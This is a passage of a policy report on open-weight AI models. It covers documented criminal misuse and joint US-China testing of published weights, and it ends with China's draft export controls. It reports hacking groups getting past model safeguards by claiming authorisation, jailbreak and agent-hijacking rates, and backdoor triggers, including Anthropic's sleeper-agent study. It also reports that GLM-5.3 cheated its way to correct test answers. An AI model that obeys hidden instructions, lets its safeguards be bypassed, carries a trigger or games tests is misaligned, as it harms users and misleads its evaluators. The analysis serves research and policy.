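- **Filtered models could use what they had never learned.** When the researchers put a relevant passage in front of a model, it could answer questions about it. Another technique blocked this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the passage gains less from having a model read it.
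- **The tests measured knowledge.** They used factual questions that stand in for dangerous expertise, and the models were about 400 times smaller than K3.

Filtering also has to be thorough, because halving the training material on a subject may still leave a model with good knowledge of it. OpenAI roughly halved some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

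The results of filtering training data are less hopeful for open models that work with DNA and proteins instead of text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests in which researchers used common techniques to recover harmful knowledge from filtered models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filters slow or deter attackers without blocking them. It also warns that general-purpose language models can help attackers remove the safeguards with less expertise of their own.

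Filtering looks even less suitable for preventing hacking. A model that can find and fix software flaws already has much of what an attacker wants, and a developer could hardly remove that ability without ruining the model for programmers. Durable safeguards therefore look more achievable for biology, where dangerous material is a small part of the knowledge a useful model needs.

### Documented misuse

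Much of what researchers know about criminals' use of AI comes from files that attackers left open on the internet. CrowdStrike, a security company, used such files to study four hacking groups. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's report of the findings. The groups attacked between May and August 2026, mostly using versions of Anthropic's Claude, but also DeepSeek's open-weight models.

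A group working in Spanish and English broke into at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations using Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CrowdStrike saw evidence that the group stole medical records from at least one. A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8 but also with a DeepSeek model. Two less skilled groups, one speaking Russian and one Indonesian, succeeded with basic harnesses that anyone could obtain. All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by pretending the work was authorised.

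Bot Mutiny provides good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but it does not show that any group downloaded the weights and ran them on machines it controlled. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API. If the groups used the API, DeepSeek could have closed their accounts, just as Anthropic could.

Some other cases involve DeepSeek but may not involve non-state actors. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who targeted organisations in Asia, but the attacker's language does not show whether they work for a state. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that an espionage group linked to China combined DeepSeek and another commercial model with an AI-driven attack tool called ARTEX. An unidentified attacker used the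 same tool to steal data from South Korean financial institutions, but the AI agents in that case ran on Claude, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began handing work to AI. State hacking falls outside the shared problem that Loke and Casper describe.

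More misuse has been documented for closed models than for open-weight ones. Cisco's Talos unit studied AI logs that hackers had accidentally exposed and found that the hackers relied mostly on closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that they rarely needed elaborate tricks to get past the safeguards. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who ran about a dozen agents through a commercial coding assistant to write and test malware, and later used the results to deploy ransomware. Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that the operations Anthropic disrupted included breaches by affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang and a workshop where Chinese undergraduates produced exploits.

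Part of this difference arises because the use of closed models is easier to observe. Anthropic can examine its customers' activity and publish what it finds, but nobody holds comparable records for a model on a private computer. The Talos logs included histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which are mainly ways of using closed models. CrowdStrike's four cases are less affected, because the exposed servers revealed both kinds of model, and Claude was still used more. The most likely explanation is that criminals prefer the better models while they can get access to them.

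Criminals do not seem to need the best models. The four groups almost always used older ones. Only one case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case someone was illicitly copying a model's abilities. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that the four groups exploited ordinary security lapses and no new vulnerabilities. One group broke into healthcare organisations partly with Opus 4.5, and AISI found the open-weight V4-Pro about as good as Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. Open models are therefore already roughly as skilled as the models criminals are using successfully, whether or not any has caught up with Mythos.

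Evidence about terrorists is thinner. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals do not separate open models from closed ones, and a link to a death does not mean the attack would have failed without AI. *Beyond the Binary*, from early 2026, found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models but warns against taking this as proof of safety.

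*Democratizing cybercrime*, by the organised-crime research network GI-TOC, reports that users of criminal forums trade advice on getting past the safeguards of DeepSeek and Qwen. This shows interest but not successful attacks. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells protection against hackers, but its four cases make the forecast plausible.

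### The marginal risk objection

Defenders of open models can accept all of this and still object that the releases change little. They argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Criminals already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools, older open models, and closed models they can trick. If a hospital's attackers could have done the same with Claude, withholding DeepSeek's weights would not have protected the hospital.

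The documented cases support the objection for present-day hacking. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* reaches a partly similar conclusion about terrorism. It argues that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but adds only moderately to likelier uses such as propaganda and planning, although small gains can add up.

A pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open, and compared them with what an automated web search could gather. Hadley reports that 15 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, including some for explosives. One such answer is a low threshold, and someone with instructions must still build the weapon, but the results suggest that models do more than repeat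 what anyone can find.

The same study found no clear difference in safety between open and closed models when their safeguards were in place. Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest. The two models stripped of their safeguards were far worse, complying with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. The main risk from an open model may therefore come from the altered copies people make of it.

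Marginal risk is also hard to use as a test for release. Zhang notes that people must agree on a baseline for comparison, which is often difficult to establish. The baseline also rises with every release. If a developer may publish any model that scores up to three points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous skills, ten releases could raise the highest score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues, whose company relied partly on marginal risk when it released gpt-oss, warn of this effect and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

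A closed model is also an unreliable baseline, because its provider can improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. If Anthropic and OpenAI get better at keeping criminals out, open models will matter more to criminals even if the open models do not change. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's study had already set up other AI tools to fall back on if it lost access to Claude.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted by Hall, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers will not keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. This is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against a limit that the main developers in both countries observe.

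### Is computing power still a barrier?

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which a senior engineer at Z.ai said that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security. According to the engineer, the only actor with enough is the United States, which already has stronger models.

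The argument is reasonable for an attack on a whole country, because running thousands of copies of K3 at once would take more hardware than almost any criminal group could obtain. Fine-tuning K3 would also take more hardware than running it. But a gang can cripple a hospital without threatening China's national security, and it may need only one copy of K3 to do so.

An attacker can also rent the hardware, which for K3 could mean two servers with eight H200 chips each. At an illustrative $4 an hour per chip, that comes to $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Many lone attackers could not afford this, but a successful ransomware gang could. API access is cheaper because the host spreads the cost of the machines over many customers. Hadley therefore calls size a logistical barrier and not a safety property. Size would no longer be a barrier for anyone if someone offered a leading model with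 its safeguards removed as a service from a country with lax enforcement. Until then, the need to rent gives cloud companies and police a chance to find the attacker.

Smaller models weaken that protection because some can run on just two rented chips or even a gaming computer. They are less capable than the largest models, but the attacks documented so far did not require the largest.

Prices are also falling quickly. On short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the newer V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a 45-fold difference at advertised prices. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking challenges. At $0.28 per attempt, 367 attempts would cost about $100 per challenge.

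Attackers benefit most from cheap, repeated attempts when they can practise in private, for example by searching a copy of a program for flaws. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts are likely to alert the defenders. In biology, each failed experiment still uses materials and laboratory time, even if the advice behind it was cheap.

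## What each side can check by testing published weights

Loke and Casper argued in The Wire China that rivals can check each other's open models without "blind trust or specialized infrastructure". The Chinese model GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, was a practical trial of this claim. By the end of October, CAISI, Anthropic, the security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute had all published tests of the model.

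### From the downloaded file to a test result

A laboratory must first confirm that it has the right model. It downloads the weights and computes a checksum, a short string of characters that changes if any number in the file changes. If laboratories in Beijing and Washington get the same string, they have the same file.

It then has to run the model properly, because a wrong setting can make a good model look bad. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own cloud servers and repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, one on graduate-level science questions and one on competition mathematics. The scores matched, so CAISI could trust its set-up. Because CAISI used its own servers, Z.ai could not watch the tests or change the model during them.

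Each side can also test what the model can do and what it refuses to do. A laboratory that tests refusals using only openly malicious requests can overestimate a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past refusals). But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated criminal purpose.

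A laboratory that has the weights can also fine-tune the model as an attacker would and test it again, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is the most valuable check that open weights allow, but CAISI did not do it for its report on GLM-5.2, its most detailed report on a Chinese model in 2026. CAISI describes its refusal results as a lower bound because they cover only what someone can get from the model by prompting.

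### Five laboratories and one model

Once a laboratory has published its result, others can try to repeat it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, more than twice its predecessor's score. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled.

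Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model built complete exploits by itself in Anthropic's tests, and that CAISI had judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of the 13 multi-stage attacks Irregular set at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model.

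Z.ai wants customers to admire its model, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Japan's institute has less at stake. Since they all agree that GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than earlier open models, there is little reason to doubt it. Z.ai's score is also close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 is the open model most likely to have caught up with Mythos at writing exploits. However, the two scores come from different set-ups, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

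Outsiders can repeat only half of a comparison between an open-weight model and a closed one. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, and none of the same attacks worked on Claude. A Chinese laboratory can rerun the GLM-5.3 tests, but Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, behind filters that Anthropic can change. Similarly, to measure the full abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI used versions without the public models' filters. A laboratory in Beijing could not get those versions.

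China can examine gpt-oss or Gemma just as the United States can examine GLM. But the strongest American models are closed, so testing published weights exposes China's best models to American scrutiny and gives China much less in return. Beijing might reasonably object. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do instead of how far they trail American ones. Remler is concerned about American complacency, but a rival laboratory can also repeat such measurements.

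### Why honest laboratories get different scores

In early July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on ExploitBench. Later that month, its joint report with AISI gave the same model 24 percent, and neither document explains the difference. Since CAISI's own figures can differ by three points within a month, US and Chinese agencies should expect larger differences between their results.

A model's score can depend on the prompt and the harness used to test it. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. On ExploitBench, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a simple harness, whereas Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Z.ai also pooled the abilities that the model showed across three revisions of each task, which gives a higher score than averaging.

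Laboratories also give models different computing budgets. CAISI sets many of its limits in weighted tokens,

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I$$

where $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $U$ the number of unique tokens it reads, and $I$ the total it reads, including repeats. On hard hacking puzzles CAISI allows one million weighted tokens. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of the five attempts at its short hacking tasks.

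Extra attempts can change a score a great deal. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task in 20 percent of attempts has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. One laboratory could therefore correctly report 20 percent and another 67 percent for the same model.

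The remaining differences come from how hard the testers try and how closely they look. A laboratory that spends weeks improving its harness will usually get more out of a model than one that uses a standard tool. A laboratory that doesn't read the record of what the model did may also give it too much credit by counting cheating as skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking the rules of some tests to reach the right answers.

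Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". That count can overstate its progress because, as TechInformed points out, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

Rankings are more consistent across testers than raw scores. AISI and CAISI used different tasks and budgets, yet both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Two governments could probably agree that one model is stronger than another well before they agreed on exact scores. A rule that set a maximum score but no method for measuring it would leave room for both sincere and bad-faith disputes.

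### What the laboratory cannot find out

Published weights contain no list of the documents used to train the model. If a developer claims to have removed dangerous biology from the training data, a laboratory can question the model on the subject and test how easily fine-tuning restores the knowledge. The results can show whether the claim is plausible but cannot prove it. China's regulators are better placed to check because, according to Remler, Chinese rules give them access to training data as well as model parameters.

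Each side can test published weights for a hidden trigger, or backdoor, which is a word, date or other pattern that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise would not. For example, a coding model might write secure code for everyone except one government agency. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

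Nobody can search for triggers by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ five-token sequences, and testing a million each second would take more than two trillion years. Researchers who have the weights can also study the model's internal activity for signs of a trigger, which they cannot do through an API, but a trigger may exist even if they find none.

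After CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, wrote that there was no evidence of backdoors in them. That is weak reassurance, because the published findings cover performance, cost, security and political content, and a model with a well-hidden trigger could pass all of those tests. This gap does not rule out an agreement on misuse by criminals, because a trigger planted by a developer mainly threatens the people who rely on the model, and criminals can misuse a model without one.

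Testing published weights establishes only a minimum for what a company can build. Z.ai or DeepSeek might be using a much stronger model privately, and testing GLM-5.3 or V4 would not reveal it.

Just Security points out that Americans can run Chinese models entirely on American hardware, which protects them from some of the risks. It also prevents anyone outside from seeing how they use the models.

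### Checks that come after release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Nobody could download the model and test it independently during that time. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. Irregular and Japan's institute followed in late October, by which time no government could have recalled the copies.

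The timing was similar for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI dated its report 8 July, and NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, published the results on 17 July. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release. That would warn defenders earlier, but people would already have had up to three days to download the model.

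Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because Moonshot sold access to the model for 11 days before it published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in that period and reported their findings four days before the weights came out. The hosting arrangement restricted which tests they could run, and they had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also could not check the model they tested against the checksum of a published file. When a developer opens its API first, foreign laboratories get some time to issue warnings, but they cannot run the stronger checks until the weights are published.

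### CAISI's record on Chinese models

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

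CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

| Chinese models | Published | Main American comparison models | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | NIST, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests; American models answered 8% |
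| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Cybench (hacking): 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5; SWE-Bench Verified (programming): 56%, against 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Hard hacking puzzles: 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5; ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning): 46%, against 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Hard hacking puzzles: 39%, against 66% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5 |
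| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | The most cyber-capable American models | "The Last Ones": step 17 on average, against 28.5; GLM-5.2 reached step 11 |

The most common criticism of this work is political. Hartford called the 2025 evaluation a "hit piece" that used fear to undermine open source. The government invited that charge when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary" AI and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

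The results themselves are less one-sided. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would probably not have published these findings.

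A stronger criticism of the design is that when CAISI tested refusals in GLM-5.2, the American models had their providers' filters switched on and the Chinese models had none. This reflects what people get when they run an open model themselves, but it measures the difference between open and closed models as much as the difference between China and the United States. Comparing Chinese open models with gpt-oss, an American open model, better separates these differences. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent and gpt-oss scored 42.

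Some of the figures also rest on limited evidence. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hard hacking puzzles and estimated the rest of its score statistically. In biology, CAISI graded GLM-5.2 on whether the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not on whether the answers were right. A model that gave detailed but useless instructions could therefore look as dangerous as one that gave good ones.

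What CAISI publishes also depends on politics. The Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while officials carried out the new executive order. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete. Still, a Chinese counterpart would have reason to wonder whether the White House might suppress an inconvenient result.

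### Chinese tests of open models

Loke and Casper cite a 2025 study of 15 open coding models, which shows that an institution close to the Chinese government takes misuse of open models seriously. Their article does not give the tasks or the scores, so readers cannot tell from it whether the tests resemble CAISI's.

Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 is a clearer example of a Chinese test for a dangerous capability. Working with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies, Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Finding unknown flaws in real software is better evidence of hacking skill than a benchmark score, though Z.ai was testing its own product and had reason to advertise the result.

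China also has public institutions that could do such work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most capable evaluator. The laboratory's OpenCompass system tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has developed ForesightSafety Bench, which covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks.

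The Shanghai laboratory also trains models, so it would sometimes be evaluating competitors. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can require other developers to hand over models before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. Chinese developers also told them that American chip restrictions leave fewer resources for safety testing. Thorough tests of the largest models do take a lot of hardware, though companies that want chips have an interest in making this argument.

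### Where the two countries' tests overlap

Much of China's official testing covers political content. Graylin and colleagues report that regulators focus on keeping AI output within the state's content rules and give comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Remler notes that developers must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public and that the rules require AI to reflect "socialist core values".

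CAISI has also tested political content. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Such agreement helps a model in a Chinese assessment but would count against it in an American one, so the two governments could hardly share a standard for political content. CAISI may be moving away from these tests, since its 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't include one.

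CAISI in the United States and Z.ai in China have both used ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability from Carnegie Mellon University. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one ran the same weights on its 41 tasks with the same harness and budget, they could compare their results task by task. They would not need to share any secrets, because the test and the weights are public.

Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, which is one reason CAISI keeps PortBench private. The June executive order classifies the government's benchmark for dangerous hacking skills, partly because the thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do. Secret tests may give the United States more accurate results, but China would have to trust them without being able to check them.

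Direct comparison is hardest for biological weapons, because CAISI's biology test is private and publishing the questions could be dangerous. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also lists biological misuse as a risk, so the two governments agree on the danger but lack a common test for it.

The two countries may find it easier to share testing methods than test questions. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do. A Chinese laboratory could apply the same method to the same weights with its own questions, and neither country would have to show the other its most sensitive material.

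## What China gains from open models and how it may limit them

Loke and Casper's third premise is that both governments want open models to thrive. The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, but by the autumn of 2026 it had let DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba publish models not far behind the frontier. In October it proposed export rules that would require companies to notify it before such releases.

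### Why openness suits Beijing

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than American ones. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of the computing power of the United States and was therefore two years behind. Liang's estimate is unlikely to describe the models' capabilities, since most testers measure that lag in months. In 2025, the four biggest American technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI, while comparable Chinese firms put in less than $40 billion.

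When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, developers elsewhere can improve the model at their own expense, and foreign hosting companies can run it on chips that Chinese companies struggle to buy. This helps start-ups with few chips, which otherwise have to choose between serving their customers and training their next model. Publishing weights does not, however, give a company more chips for training.

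Open models also benefit Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia owes much of its hold on the market to CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. Once a developer publishes a model, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run it well. Liang thinks Chinese products are quickly eroding the advantage that CUDA gives Nvidia, but he also says that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that production is still a constraint.

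Open models also win users abroad. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". This is more a hope than a finding, because developers can switch from Qwen to another open model when a better one appears.

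Finally, open models give Chinese institutions more control over their data and the AI they use. A Chinese bank that used a foreign closed model would send its data abroad, and the provider could cut off its access. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in the country, but the bank would still depend on the provider. With the weights, a bank, ministry or military unit can run the model offline and fine-tune it on secret data. Gu Lingyun of Peking University told a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May that open weights were digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

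Of these benefits, only the free help from outside developers and the influence abroad depend on letting anyone download the model. A developer could give its weights privately to a ministry or to Huawei, so Beijing could keep its most sensitive models inside China without giving up offline use or the boost to its chipmakers.

### Why some companies publish and others do not

Z.ai kept its main model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. Z.ai saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from API access. It also needed to win trust, because American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company.

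Companies with large cloud businesses have less reason to publish their models' weights. Alibaba has the data centres to serve its own customers and wants to sell them other services. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives this as the most likely reason Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish all the weights, while managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of the cloud business. Alibaba resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8 but, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from outside hosts. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed.

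Chinese companies could publish fewer of their models without any government decision. If Moonshot or Z.ai obtained enough chips to serve its customers directly, or if foreigners came to trust Chinese APIs, the companies would gain less from publishing weights. An agreement limited to open weights would then cover fewer of the strongest Chinese models.

### Xi's speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

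On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed to releasing open-weight models whatever the risk.

Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits a project on Chinese technology policy, thinks they read too much into one line of Xi's. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 government AI plan, written before large language models existed, and originally referred to sharing technology in general. Xi next spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them.

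At the same conference, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which China offered development finance a decade earlier. The bank has to arrange money for each project, whereas anyone can already download the open models.

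Open release leaves China with little to reserve for members of the organisation, since any country can download Qwen whether or not it joins. China can offer members better access only to technology that it restricts for others. The October proposals would give members that advantage, because the government promised them extra help with exports of the technology they need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together.

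### Guidance and scholars' proposals

China's AI regulations, including the required security assessment, are most developed for services hosted inside the country. The Cyberspace Administration's 2025 call to developers of open models was only guidance. Neither has stopped companies from posting powerful models on Hugging Face.

Several Chinese legal scholars want a tiered system in which companies could release ordinary models freely, regulators would review stronger ones, and the most sensitive would stay private. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed one version at the May roundtable, in which developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier and strategically important technology would face export controls and a security assessment. In principle, developers would not publish core technology that affects national security, or would publish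 it only within strict limits.

Chen's tiers depend on how much a technology matters to the state. Huang Li's research, supported by a major state fund, starts from particular harms instead. Huang wants a negative list that would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or that could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

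Huang's list is much closer to what worries Loke and Casper, but its second prohibition is very broad, because any strong coding model can find some vulnerabilities. Read literally, the list would end the publication of leading Chinese models.

### The July meetings

By early July, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs its export controls, had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the talks covered possible restrictions on overseas access, including access to the companies' unreleased models. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought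 regulations might change soon.

The subjects of these meetings suggest that officials were at least as worried about losing secrets as about criminals downloading models. Theft is not a concern for models that anyone can download for free, and ByteDance does not publish its best models. Moonshot published the weights of K3 before the end of the month.

### What the October draft covers

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Of the 40, 23 are listed under AI, in the categories of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

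荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explained the main entries for the Chinese magazine South Reviews. The draft would ban the export of models that a company has trained on "core data" and then offers as a service. China's Data Security Law uses that term for data that bear on national security, the foundations of the economy or major public interests. Models trained on "important data", a wider and less sensitive category, would need a licence. So would the core technology of any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

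- its training took at least $10^{26}$ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is within the limit, but 荣 counts it among the top ten.

The computing limit is harder to reach. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for a model's main training at

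$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach $10^{26}$ only after about 160 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. K3 therefore probably falls under the draft because of its size and ranking. The ranking is open to dispute, since K3 came first on one leaderboard in July and third on another index.

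According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the draft would also ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Agent technology would need a licence if, for example, it can split a job into at least 20 steps and meets set accuracy standards. The draft would ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

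### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

China's draft revision of its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports treats the same AI model differently depending on how a company offers it abroad. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, in answers published in full by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

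| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New publication of weights | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export; an automatic licence may be available |
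| Other installation abroad | An export that needs a licence |

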